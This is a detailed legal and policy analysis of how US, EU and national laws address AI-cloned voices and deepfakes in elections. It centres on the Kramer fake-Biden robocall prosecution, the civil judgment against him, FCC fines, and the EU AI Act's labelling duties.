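A law that covered only impersonation would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge if it required intent to make listeners think the recording was real, exempted parody even without a label, and let only the person imitated sue. California's 2019 law, under which only the candidate could sue and had to prove actual malice, came close to this. The suits against the 2024 laws did not challenge it, but nobody is known to have used it.

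### Lies about when and how to vote

The narrowest option is to punish lies about the voting process. Mendez named it as a possible alternative, citing the law professor Eugene Volokh, who argues that such lies pose fewer constitutional problems than lies about candidates. The Supreme Court also remarked in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may forbid messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That case was about clothing at polling stations, so the remark was not a ruling on the question.

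The same group, the Minnesota Voters Alliance, has since challenged a law of this kind. Minnesota makes it a crime, in the 60 days before an election, to knowingly tell people something false about voting in order to keep someone from voting. The law applies to any medium, so it covers a cloned voice. On 20 August 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, blocked the state from enforcing the law against the Alliance, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026).

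The dispute was over who may vote. The judges accepted that the group's statement might be false but treated it as an opinion, and wrote that the government "cannot endorse one view and criminalize the other". They also rejected the argument that such speech loses its protection because it keeps people from voting.

The Eighth Circuit's ruling weakens the case for a narrow law but probably does not defeat it. A law would have a good chance of surviving if it covered only the date, place and method of voting, and required proof that the speaker knew the truth and meant to keep people from voting. A recording in which a cloned official moves polling day to Wednesday, for example, expresses no opinion. The ruling makes it risky to include eligibility, because who may vote can be a contested legal question on which people hold opinions.

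That line could be hard to apply. The fake Biden call implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote again in November, which is arguably a claim about eligibility rather than a wrong date. The claim was plainly false, and no one seriously disputed that, so a court would probably treat it differently from the Alliance's statement.

A narrow law would also not cover most of the known fakes. The recordings of Michal Šimečka, Supriya Sule and David Almeida were all about the character or conduct of politicians. Among the well-known deceptive clones described so far, only the Biden call gave false information about voting, and New Hampshire already had a law against that.

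### The enforcement record

The Montana commissioner's letters are the clearest official action taken under any of these laws, and they led to an injunction against the state. In Texas, Vikki Goodwin's complaint to the sheriff is not known to have led to charges. Neither case concerned audio alone. Records of smaller cases can be hard to find, particularly in state courts, so there may have been penalties that are not publicly known. But a state that convicted someone over a cloned voice would probably have announced it, as New Hampshire announced its charges against Kramer under older laws.

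Some of the reasons lie in the laws. Many apply for only 60 or 90 days every other year. Some require proof of intent to deceive, although others cover a distributor who merely should have known the content was false. Opponents who can afford a lawyer can also challenge a law before the state enforces it, as the plaintiffs in Hawaii did. Prosecutors may hesitate to bring a case that could end with a judge striking down the statute.

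It is too early to say that the laws have no effect, since a campaign may add a label or drop a clip on its lawyers' advice without the public knowing. The law firm Wiley advised makers of political advertisements to check the law in every state where the ads run. Such advice affects established committees and consultants, but anonymous forgers are unlikely to seek it.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

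Congress has not set a national rule on deepfakes in elections. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write one and said that the existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate applies whatever technology someone uses. Before the 2026 midterms, House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won a majority.

Other politicians in Washington want to remove state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that the order directed federal agencies to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws they consider onerous, to withhold funding from states that pass AI regulations, and to have the Federal Trade Commission issue rules overriding state law.

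An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so its effect depends on what the agencies and courts do with it. The task force is not publicly known to have sued over an election deepfake law. But the Justice Department has supported Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI against another Minnesota law, which bans AI-made nude images of real people (Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026)). A district judge refused to block that law on 4 September 2026, but an appeals court temporarily blocked it four weeks later (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)).

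Supporters of a federal override argue that companies cannot comply with dozens of different state rules. The consumer group Public Citizen, which tracks the state laws, replies that overriding them without a strong national standard would leave voters with no protection. The supporters' argument has some force for advertisers who run the same message in many states, but little for forgers, who ignore the rules. Section 230 is so far the only federal statute that has overridden a state's election deepfake law.

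## 2025 to 2026: how the New Hampshire cases ended

New Hampshire prosecuted Steve Kramer under two election laws that do not mention AI, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. Five months later a federal court ordered him to pay damages to three voters who had received his fake Biden robocall. He has refused to pay either the damages or the FCC's $6 million fine. The three companies that handled the calls had already left the litigation, two of them by agreeing to new duties.

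| Outcome | Date | Days after the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Voters drop their lawsuit against Lingo | 26 March 2025 | 430 |
| Life and Voice Broadcasting settle with the voters | 23 May 2025 | 488 |
| Jury acquits Kramer | 13 June 2025 | 509 |
| Federal court orders Kramer to pay the voters | 21 November 2025 | 670 |

### The trial in Laconia

Prosecutors in several counties had charged Kramer, and their cases became a single trial before a Belknap County jury, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Kramer faced eleven felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and eleven misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to one year. He admitted ordering the calls, so the trial was about his purpose and whether the two laws applied to what he had done.

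Kramer testified on 11 June that he had meant the calls as a warning. He said that people often contacted him about using AI in campaigns and that the lack of rules worried him, so he made it his New Year's resolution to act. Associated Press' *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) quotes him telling the jury, "This is going to be my one good deed this year." In a February 2024 radio interview, which the FCC cited when it fined him, he had compared himself to a security tester who gets through airport checks to expose their flaws.

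His choice of caller ID gives that story some support. Kathy Sullivan, the former state party chair whose number he had displayed, testified that Kramer called her months later and said he had used her number because he knew she would contact the police and the media. He had given investigators a similar explanation in February 2024. Sullivan told the jury she did not believe him, and he had not behaved like a security tester after the calls, since he kept quiet for five weeks until the magician exposed him.

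Kramer's other main argument was that the primary was not a real election. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the party's calendar and threatened not to seat the state's delegates at its convention, though it later dropped the threat. The defence argued that this made the January vote only a straw poll, which the voter suppression law did not cover.

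Prosecutors tried to keep this argument from the jury. The Associated Press's *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025) reports that Judge Elizabeth Leonard refused in March 2025 to exclude it, because the committee's actions and Kramer's understanding of them were relevant to his intent. She agreed to tell jurors that the state had held its presidential primary as the law defines it, but left them free to reject that. Litterst's *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial* reports that the defence then called Secretary of State David Scanlan and questioned him about the primary.

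The straw-poll argument looks weak as a point of law, because a party's dispute over delegates does not cancel a state-run election. It was stronger on the question of intent, because a man who sincerely thought the vote was meaningless might not have believed he was depriving anyone of anything.

Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the defence disputed the impersonation charges by arguing that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. The charges accused Kramer of falsely representing himself as a candidate, through his own conduct or someone else's. That wording more easily fits a person who phones voters and claims to be the candidate than a consultant who has a company play them a recording.

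The jury acquitted Kramer on 13 June. The defence had disputed his intent, the status of the election and Biden's status as a candidate, but the jury gave no reasons, so it is unclear which of these points, if any, persuaded the jurors. The verdict also leaves open how the two laws apply to cloned voices, because prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal and a jury's decision is not a precedent for other courts.

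### The voters' lawsuit

The civil case had begun on 14 March 2024, 53 days after the calls, according to a case record at Ohio State University. The plaintiffs were the League of Women Voters, a national organisation that encourages voting, its New Hampshire branch, and three voters who had received the call. They sued Kramer, Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and Life.

The plaintiffs' most ambitious claim relied on section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing a person for voting, or attempting to do so. The law was an imperfect fit because the fake Biden message was false but contained no open threat. The plaintiffs argued that it made an implicit threat by suggesting that people who voted in January would lose their vote in November. They also sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two New Hampshire laws on political phone calls.

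On 26 March 2025, Judge Steven McAuliffe refused a request by Life and Voice Broadcasting to dismiss the case. All three voters had realised that the call was fake and had voted anyway, but McAuliffe held that they were still victims of an unlawful attempt to keep them from voting, Government Technology reported. The League argued that it could sue too because it had diverted staff and money to correcting the message. McAuliffe described that question as "a close and difficult call", according to a later order of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire.

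The plaintiffs had also asked on 26 April 2024 for a preliminary injunction, which could have restrained the defendants before the November presidential election. A magistrate judge recommended that McAuliffe, the district judge, deny the request. She thought that the League lacked the right to ask for an injunction, that none of the plaintiffs had shown they would suffer irreparable harm without one, and that their request was too vague. McAuliffe denied it on 27 March 2025, 11 months after the request and almost five months after the election.

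#### What the companies agreed to

Lingo was the first defendant to leave the case. In September 2024 the League of Women Voters argued that a court order against the company was still needed despite its settlement with the FCC. Six months later the plaintiffs permanently dropped their claims against Lingo. League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal With Prejudice* (2025) left each side to pay its own costs and imposed no duties on Lingo beyond those it already owed the FCC.

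Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted more. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), they acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters", and they agreed to:

- train a compliance team to recognise deceptive election messages;
- collect a signed statement from the client for every number it wants to display as caller ID;
- check by software that the client using a number is the one that signed for it;
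- have an employee listen to each recording and approve or reject the campaign;
- cancel the contract of any client who uses spoofed numbers or intimidating messages, without a refund, refuse that client's future business and alert the authorities.

Having an employee listen to the recording is probably the best safeguard on this list. Anyone who heard Biden telling Democrats to stay at home would have had good reason to stop Kramer's campaign, but the same employee might not recognise a clone of a county sheriff's voice. The signed statements are weaker because they resemble the promise from Life that the FCC dismissed in Lingo's case. The software only compares one claim by the client with another, so a client who lies on the form will pass.

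The companies paid no damages. The court can punish a breach as contempt, but the judgment requires no outside monitor or regular reports, so the plaintiffs would first have to find out about the breach.

#### How the court reached $7,500 a voter

Kramer never answered the lawsuit, and the court noted his apparent efforts to avoid receiving the papers. It recorded his default on 29 August 2024. After the companies settled, the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who has not defended the case. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire set out her proposals in a *Report and Recommendation* on 17 October 2025.

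| Law | What was unlawful about the call | Basic award | After trebling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCPA | It played an artificial or recorded voice to a home line without consent | $500 | $1,500 |
| New Hampshire RSA 664:14-a | It did not say who was calling or who had paid | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| New Hampshire RSA 664:14-b | It misrepresented where the call came from | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Total for each voter | | $2,500 | $7,500 |

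Section 11(b) added no money to the award. If the defendant acted knowingly or wilfully, a court may double or treble the TCPA award and must double or treble the New Hampshire awards. Saint-Marc trebled what the voters won, based on evidence of Kramer's intent that came largely from the FCC's order against him. This is the only known practical use of the order so far.

The three voters were awarded $22,500 in total, or $7,500 each. Few people will go to court over one phone call, even for that amount, but if the recipients of all 9,581 calls had sued and won as much, the awards would have totaled about $72 million, twelve times the FCC's fine.

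Saint-Marc also explained why the acquittal did not block the voters' lawsuit. They were suing under different laws and had to show only that their claims were more likely true than not, while prosecutors had to prove theirs beyond a reasonable doubt.

#### A narrower injunction

The plaintiffs wanted an order forbidding Kramer to break section 11(b), the TCPA or the two state laws. Judges distrust such "obey the law" injunctions because violating an injunction can be punished as contempt, so the order has to make clear what it forbids. Saint-Marc added that the TCPA lets a court prohibit the particular violation that led to the lawsuit, but apparently not every violation of the statute. She was also more cautious because Kramer was not there to object.

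Instead, she barred Kramer from five kinds of conduct. He may not run a deceptive and coercive robocall campaign that tries to frighten people out of voting, falsify caller ID on election calls, or misrepresent where a political call comes from. He may not send recorded political messages that fail to say within 30 seconds whom they are for and who paid. He also may not use an automatic dialling system for election calls in which an altered recording makes someone seem to say something they did not, unless that person has agreed.

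The prohibition on altered recordings may not cover calls like Kramer's. It uses the TCPA's definition of an automatic dialling system, which the Supreme Court limited in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator, and Kramer worked from a list of voters. The other prohibitions would still cover a repeat of the New Hampshire calls, but none of the five would stop him from posting a cloned voice on social media.

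On 21 November 2025 the court entered judgment against Kramer on all four claims, awarding the damages Saint-Marc had proposed and imposing a nationwide ban. Saint-Marc had reasoned that a nationwide order was justified even after *Trump v. CASA* because a national organisation could not get complete relief from an order limited to New Hampshire.

#### How much the judgment is worth as precedent

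The ruling is a weaker precedent than a lawyer for the League of Women Voters suggested in calling it "a critical precedent against the weaponization of artificial intelligence in elections". Kramer did not answer the complaint, so the court treated its factual allegations as admitted, and nobody argued his side on the law. This affected the finding of irreparable harm, which the plaintiffs had failed to establish when the companies opposed them but did establish against Kramer once Saint-Marc took their allegations as true. She also mentioned his lack of remorse, but that explains only part of the difference.

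The judgment also does not settle whether private parties can sue under section 11(b). Lingo had argued that they cannot, but nobody remained to press the objection after Lingo left the case, so Saint-Marc assumed "without deciding" that they can. Saint-Marc noted that a federal court in Washington state had allowed such suits in 2023 and that one in Alabama had ruled against them in 2025. The Justice Department had supported private lawsuits in this case in July 2024, according to Telecompetitor, a trade publication.

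McAuliffe's March 2025 decision is more useful to future plaintiffs because the companies' lawyers had argued the other side. It supports the view that a deceptive call can count as attempted intimidation even if it fools none of the plaintiffs. But he was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law, and another judge is free to disagree.

### The unpaid judgment and the unpaid fine

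Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the $22,500. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* quotes his reason for ignoring the lawsuit: "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts." But the court had recorded his default more than nine months before the acquittal, so the acquittal cannot explain his initial failure to respond.

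He owes the voters this money whether or not he agrees with the judgment. The debt accrues interest, and the voters can ask a court to seize property or wages to cover it. Their lawyers said they would explore further action if he did not pay. No payment or seizure is publicly known.

The $6 million is different, as the Supreme Court made clear on 4 June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*. The FCC had fined four mobile carriers a total of about $196 million for failing to protect customers' location data. The carriers argued that the fines violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial in many civil cases. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Court barred the financial markets regulator from imposing fraud penalties through in-house hearings.

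The Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one, reasoning that its fines are not binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), when someone refuses to pay, the FCC refers the matter to the Justice Department, which has five years from the date of the order to sue. If it sues, a jury can hear the whole case from the beginning, and the FCC's findings have no effect in that trial. Until the government wins, the fine earns no interest, there is no penalty for not paying, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the person in other proceedings. The U.S. government (2026) had argued in its brief that nobody has a legal duty to pay before then.

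Kramer has therefore broken no law by not paying the $6 million fine. As far as is publicly known, the government has not sued him to collect it. The FCC released the order on 30 September 2024, so the government has until the end of September 2029 to sue. If the current administration does not, the next one will have about eight months to decide whether to do so.

The Justice Department does sometimes sue over such fines. It took Scott Rhodes, a Montana man, to court over a $9.9 million FCC fine for 4,959 spoofed robocalls, or $2,000 a call, the same rate the FCC used for Kramer. A federal court ordered Rhodes to pay the full amount and issued an injunction against him.

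A case against Kramer would be strong on the facts because he has described most of them himself. Liability under the Truth in Caller ID Act does not depend on whether the primary was a real election, at least for the harm to Sullivan. His reason for choosing her number would help the government, because if he picked her expecting her to raise the alarm, he must have expected the calls to reach her. But a jury would decide his intent afresh, and one jury has already heard his explanation and acquitted him, though of different offences and under a stricter standard of proof.

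The Justice Department may decline to sue for reasons other than the evidence. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists limited resources, other litigation priorities and unrelated policy concerns among the possible reasons, and notes that a fine then cannot be enforced. Loyaan Egal, who co-wrote it, headed the FCC bureau that investigated Kramer.

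The ruling could weaken later fines too. In Broadband Breakfast's *Companies Might Consider Nonpayment After Supreme Court Upheld FCC Fine Powers*, the lawyer Michael Pryor says the regulated industries had not widely understood that the fines were non-binding. A phone company still has reasons to settle, since it deals with the FCC constantly and a finding of wrongdoing can drive away customers. A consultant like Kramer has no such relationship with the FCC to protect. The ruling concerned only fines, so the FCC can still threaten to let other carriers block a company's calls, as it did with Lingo.

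### The AI voice ruling after *McLaughlin*

A week after Kramer's acquittal, the Supreme Court also reduced the weight of the FCC's February 2024 ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a lawsuit over unwanted advertising faxes, the lower courts had treated an FCC interpretation of the TCPA as binding. The Court held that district judges must interpret the statute themselves, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect.

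If a voter sues a company over a call made with conversational AI, the company can now argue that the FCC was wrong. It will probably lose, because "artificial" naturally describes a voice that software generates. But judges could disagree, and callers would then have no uniform rule until the appeals courts settled the question. Calls like Kramer's are unaffected because they play a recording, and Saint-Marc did not need the FCC's ruling to find that Kramer had broken the statute.

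Under *McLaughlin*, judges could also go on reading "artificial" to include AI even if a later FCC withdrew the ruling. The FCC can still exempt some calls from the consent requirement. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked it to let political callers use AI voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) reports that an FCC spokesperson said there were "zero plans" to act on the request, and the ruling was still in force six days before the midterm elections.

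Kramer could also rely on *McLaughlin* if the government sued him to collect the fine. The judge would then have to decide independently whether a violation of the Truth in Caller ID Act requires a victim who acted on the lie. The Act's wording favours the FCC's view that it does not.

### Was existing law enough?

Before the 2026 midterms, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Prosecutors busted the Biden deepfake without an AI law. That's the point* argued that elections do not need special AI laws. The claim holds for the first four months of the case, when investigators used telephone records and older laws to trace the calls, warn voters, identify Kramer and charge him.

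Prosecutors lost on all 22 counts against Kramer, and the only court judgment against him was entered by default because he did not appear. As far as is publicly known, he has paid none of the $6,022,500 in fines and damages. Lingo's $1 million penalty is the only one that anyone in the case agreed to pay.

It is less clear that an AI law would have changed the verdict. Kramer argued that he meant to warn people, that the primary did not count and that Biden was not a candidate. He could have made the same arguments under a deepfake law that required intent to influence an election or protected only candidates. A statute that expressly covered write-in candidates and party primaries would have removed the last two, but legislators could add the same wording to the old offences without mentioning AI.

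A later New Hampshire case, tried under a dedicated deepfake offence, also ended in acquittal. In September 2026 a jury found the social media influencer Jaxen Cole not guilty on two felony counts of fraudulent use of deepfakes, according to Martin, in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*. One influencer's acquittal is little evidence of how the offence would work against an election robocall, but it shows that naming the technology in a statute does not guarantee a conviction.

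The older laws had the most effect on the phone companies, which had businesses to protect. Besides its stricter rules on caller ID, Lingo had to hire a senior manager who understood the authentication system, CyberScoop reported. Life and Voice Broadcasting must now listen to campaign messages before sending them, which neither the TCPA nor the Truth in Caller ID Act requires of a calling company. The threat of liability under existing law was enough to obtain these promises, but they bind only the companies that made them, so a consultant can still take a cloned-voice recording to a competitor that has made no such promise.

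## The European Union and the United Kingdom, 2024 to 2026

The European Union puts general duties on whole industries, whereas the phone companies in the New Hampshire cases accepted new duties one at a time, under threat of liability. The EU's duties come from three laws, which have applied to the largest online platforms since August 2023, to political advertising since October 2025, and to the makers and professional users of AI tools since 2 August 2026. All three cover audio, but none gives a candidate a quick order against an anonymous clip, so anyone who needs one has to use national law. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, relies mostly on election offences and a newer online safety law.

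### How EU law divides the task

| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to elections | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Political advertising regulation | Sponsors, agencies and publishers of political advertisements | Say who paid and which election the advertisement concerns | National authorities | 6% of annual income or turnover |
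| AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that offer AI tools, and their professional users | Mark synthetic output and label deepfakes | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some companies | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to study the risks their services pose to elections and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on these steps in March 2024, ten weeks before the European Parliament elections. They recommend labelling AI-made content, setting up a team for each election and keeping in contact with national election authorities. A platform may choose other measures if it can show that they work equally well.

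The Act also lists prominent marking of realistic fakes, including audio, among the measures a platform may take. This covers fakes made with any tool, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) note, so it would include a recording of a human mimic or a crudely edited clip. But compliance depends on how a platform manages risk overall, so leaving one fake online for a day does not by itself break the law.

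The EU's political advertising regulation has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers advertisements in any medium, so a paid political clip must name its sponsor whether the voice in it is real or cloned. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. This removed one way to distribute paid fakes, but it also prevented candidates from paying to promote corrections on those platforms.

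### What the AI Act's label covers

Article 50 of the AI Act sets different duties for providers, who put an AI system on the market, and deployers, who use one for professional purposes. A provider of voice-cloning software must add a machine-readable mark to its output so that others can detect it as artificial. A deployer who makes a deepfake must tell the audience that AI generated or altered it. People must be able to see or hear this notice without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough.

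The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, but they are the fullest account of how regulators will read the article. They give the cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters as an example of a deepfake. A clip can be a deepfake even if its maker did not intend to deceive anyone. The speaker's permission does not seem to matter either, because another example is a synthetic chief executive congratulating the company's staff. A party that dubs its leader's speeches in a copy of the leader's voice would therefore probably have to label them, as Indian parties must. A clip of an invented speaker also counts if such a person could plausibly exist, so the AI newsreader in the South Korean candidate Park Seong-jin's video would have needed a label in the EU.

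The EU rule treats satire more lightly but does not exempt it. Satirists must still disclose the use of AI, in a way that does not spoil the work, and the satire must be evident to the audience. A clip that both informs and entertains needs the ordinary label. California's law failed in court partly because it required a label on satire. A similar challenge would be harder to win in the EU, because European courts accept more regulation of speech than American ones and the EU rule lets satirists choose the form of the notice.

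The labelling requirement suits campaigns that operate openly. In August 2023 Civic Platform, then Poland's main opposition party, published a video in which a clone of Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki's voice read out leaked emails, and at first it did not mention AI. A party that did this now would have to disclose the use of AI at the start. If the party merely hired an advertising agency and let it decide whether and how to use AI, only the agency would have to disclose it.

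The hidden mark could help more against a forger. If a platform or fact-checker finds one in a suspect recording, it has better evidence than detection software could give. But the duty to mark applies to finished AI systems, including free ones, and the European Commission says it does not cover free models and other components released for people to build on. A forger who runs a downloaded model such as Qwen's on a private computer may therefore produce a clone that nobody had a duty to mark, so the lack of a mark does not show that a recording is genuine.

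### The exemption for private people

The AI Act does not apply to a person who uses AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity". The scope of that exemption determines whether an ordinary user who posts a fake recording of a candidate has to label it, and the Commission changed its position on that scope within two months.

The European Commission (2026) took the stricter view in draft guidelines put out for consultation in May. It reasoned that a publicly shared deepfake was not purely personal if it might affect debate on matters of public interest. In its example, someone who made a deepfake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy and posted it on social media would have had to label it. The final guidelines, published on 20 July, omit the example and instead list deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media among the uses that the Act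 does not cover.

The narrower rule spares ordinary people a penalty meant for companies, but it exempts the volunteer or activist who fakes a candidate's voice two days before a vote. The draft seems closer to the words of the Act, since it is hard to call a public attempt to influence an election purely personal, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Article 50 does not require platforms to label content that others made and they only distribute. The guidelines "strongly" encourage platforms to keep existing labels. But a user who cuts a spoken notice off the start of a clip before reposting it will often be a private person, whom the Act does not cover either.

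A political consultant who ordered calls like Steve Kramer's would count as a professional user and have to label them. The duty also applies to people outside the EU who direct a deepfake at audiences inside it, including by posting it on the open internet.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, six days before Article 50 began to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by more than a year. Article 50's labelling duty still applied from 2 August, as the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) stresses.

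Companies whose synthetic-audio tools were already on the market before 2 August 2026 had extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add the machine-readable marks. Sweden voted on 13 September and Latvia on 3 October. Campaigns in both elections therefore had to label deepfakes, but most existing voice-cloning tools did not yet have to mark their output.

The Omnibus rewrote only the part of Article 50 on codes of practice, the voluntary documents that explain how to mark and label. The Commission must now assess whether following a code is enough to comply, and it can impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate* (2026) reports that the Commission found the current code adequate.

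The Omnibus also divided up enforcement. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those built into the largest platforms. National authorities supervise the rest, including almost everyone who uses an AI tool, so a case against a party or consultant would start with a national authority. If a national authority suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to act. The office may take up to four months, longer than most election campaigns, to say whether it will.

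Once it acts, the AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises and fine the company, and it can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. It has five years from a breach to use these powers, which suit a dispute with a software company over its marking system much better than a dispute over one recording.

The EU's Omnibus bans AI systems meant to generate intimate material of real people without their consent, or sexual material involving children, and the ban explicitly covers audio. Since 2 December it has also applied to general tools that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. No comparable EU rule stops a company from offering a tool that copies a candidate's voice.

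### Why none of this is quick

If an anonymous account posts a clone of a candidate's voice two days before the vote, the candidate can report it to the platform under the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone give notice of illegal content. A platform that learns of such content and does not act promptly can lose its protection from liability, so European candidates have more leverage than Americans have under Section 230. But the Act sets no deadline in hours, whereas India gives platforms two hours to act on a complaint about impersonation.

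The notice must also concern something illegal, and EU law does not make a deceptive deepfake of a politician illegal in itself, so the candidate has to rely on a national rule, such as one against defamation. If the clip is a political advertisement, its publisher must handle a complaint within 48 hours during the last month of the campaign. This deadline does not apply to an ordinary post from a private account, which is not an advertisement. In Slovakia in 2023, even a 48-hour deadline would not have expired until polling day.

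The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority, which is responsible for investigating and issuing fines. If a private person posted the cloned audio, they have not breached the labelling duty, so the authority has no breach to investigate.

### Ireland, October 2025

Ireland elected a president on 24 October 2025, two weeks after the political advertising regulation took effect and nine months before Article 50 did. Three days before the vote, a video made to look like a bulletin from the national broadcaster RTÉ falsely reported that Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, had withdrawn. According to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*, it contained AI-made clips of the presenter Sharon Ní Bheoláin and of Connolly. The deception relied on familiar voices, as viewers heard the news first from a newsreader they knew and then apparently from the candidate.

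The video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and received nearly 30,000 views and almost 200 shares, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Meta then removed the account behind it on the Wednesday. Copies also spread on X, and RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* reported that similar videos were still on YouTube that morning. Connolly called the video a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters, and the Electoral Commission urged people to treat online content with caution.

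Accounts differ on why Meta acted. The Irish Times says the company did so after the Irish Independent contacted it, while the Irish Examiner says it was responding to concerns raised by the Electoral Commission. Both may have contributed. In parliament on 18 November, four weeks after the video appeared, the commission's head, Art O'Leary, said his office had caught it "within minutes of it appearing online", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. If he was right, most of the 12 hours passed after officials knew about the video, and Meta was responsible for the delay. He was nevertheless happy with the response and said the system had worked with Meta.

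The Electoral Commission could only ask platforms to remove or correct false election information, because the government had not brought into force the part of a 2022 electoral law that would let it order them to. The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, also contacted the platforms, but its chairman, Jeremy Godfrey, told the same hearing that the regulator's role was to judge whether they had acted appropriately, not to ask for a removal. It would send its evaluation to the European Commission, which has the power to enforce the Digital Services Act against the platforms.

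Connolly formally complained to the Electoral Commission before the vote. Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights* argued that Irish law did too little to protect people's likenesses, and one of the firm's lawyers, Jane Bourke, called legal action over such videos "a challenge" in the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025). The first complaint came within three days and the main removal within one day. No penalty against the maker is publicly known. Connolly won with about 63% of the vote, so the video did not change the result. A similar video on the morning of a close election would be far more dangerous.

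Article 50 would probably have made little difference. The final guidelines would exempt a private person running the account. Anyone else would have had to add a clear label, and the account's name, "RTÉ News AI", would hardly have been enough, since the guidelines rule out information that people can easily miss.

### National laws that could work faster

France comes closest to offering an emergency order against an anonymous clip. Under a law of December 2018, a candidate, a party, the public prosecutor or anyone else with a legitimate interest can ask a judge to order a platform or internet provider to stop the spread of a false claim. They can do this during the three months before the month of a national election, and the judge must decide within 48 hours. The applicant does not need to know who made the claim. The law covers claims in any form, including audio.

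The procedure applies only if a claim is clearly false, likely to distort the vote, and being spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. In May 2019 a Paris court rejected the first request, which concerned a minister's tweet, partly because nobody had shown that it was being spread this way. A cloned voice recording spread by thousands of bots could meet the test, but one that people forward to their friends could not, however many did so. The next presidential election is due in April 2027, so the procedure will be available from 1 January that year.

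Polish election law is quicker still. A candidate who finds false information in campaign material can ask a court to ban it and order a correction, and the court has 24 hours to rule. The procedure works best against a rival party, because the court needs an identifiable person or group to give orders to. It would suit a case like one in Hungary in the autumn of 2025, about six months before a national election. Balázs Orbán, the prime minister's political director, shared an AI-made video in which the opposition leader Péter Magyar seemed to favour pension cuts. Magyar knew who had posted it and said he would go to the police.

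For the rerun of its presidential election in May 2025, Romania let its election bureau order platforms to take down unlawful campaign material within hours. Officials can issue such an order without finding the author, but they could also use this power to remove genuine speech, as critics fear in India and Brazil.

Italy and France also use criminal penalties. An Italian law of September 2025 provides for one to five years in prison for harming someone by spreading realistic AI-made images, video or voices of them without consent. It also raised the penalty for deceiving people about their political rights to between two and six years if the deception uses AI. That provision would closely fit a fake like the Biden robocall. Since May 2024, French criminal law has explicitly covered AI-made audio of a person published without consent, unless it is obviously artificial or carries a notice.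 Prosecution in either country would come too late to counter a fake released in the last two days of a campaign.

Denmark has proposed a right over one's own voice and appearance. The bill, which the government had aimed to bring into force at the end of March 2026, would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations shared without their consent, with an exception for satire. This would fill the gap in the Digital Services Act by making such voice clones unlawful regardless of the words used, which would give notices to platforms a clear legal basis. A candidate would not have to prove that the words were defamatory, but the platform would still choose how fast to respond.

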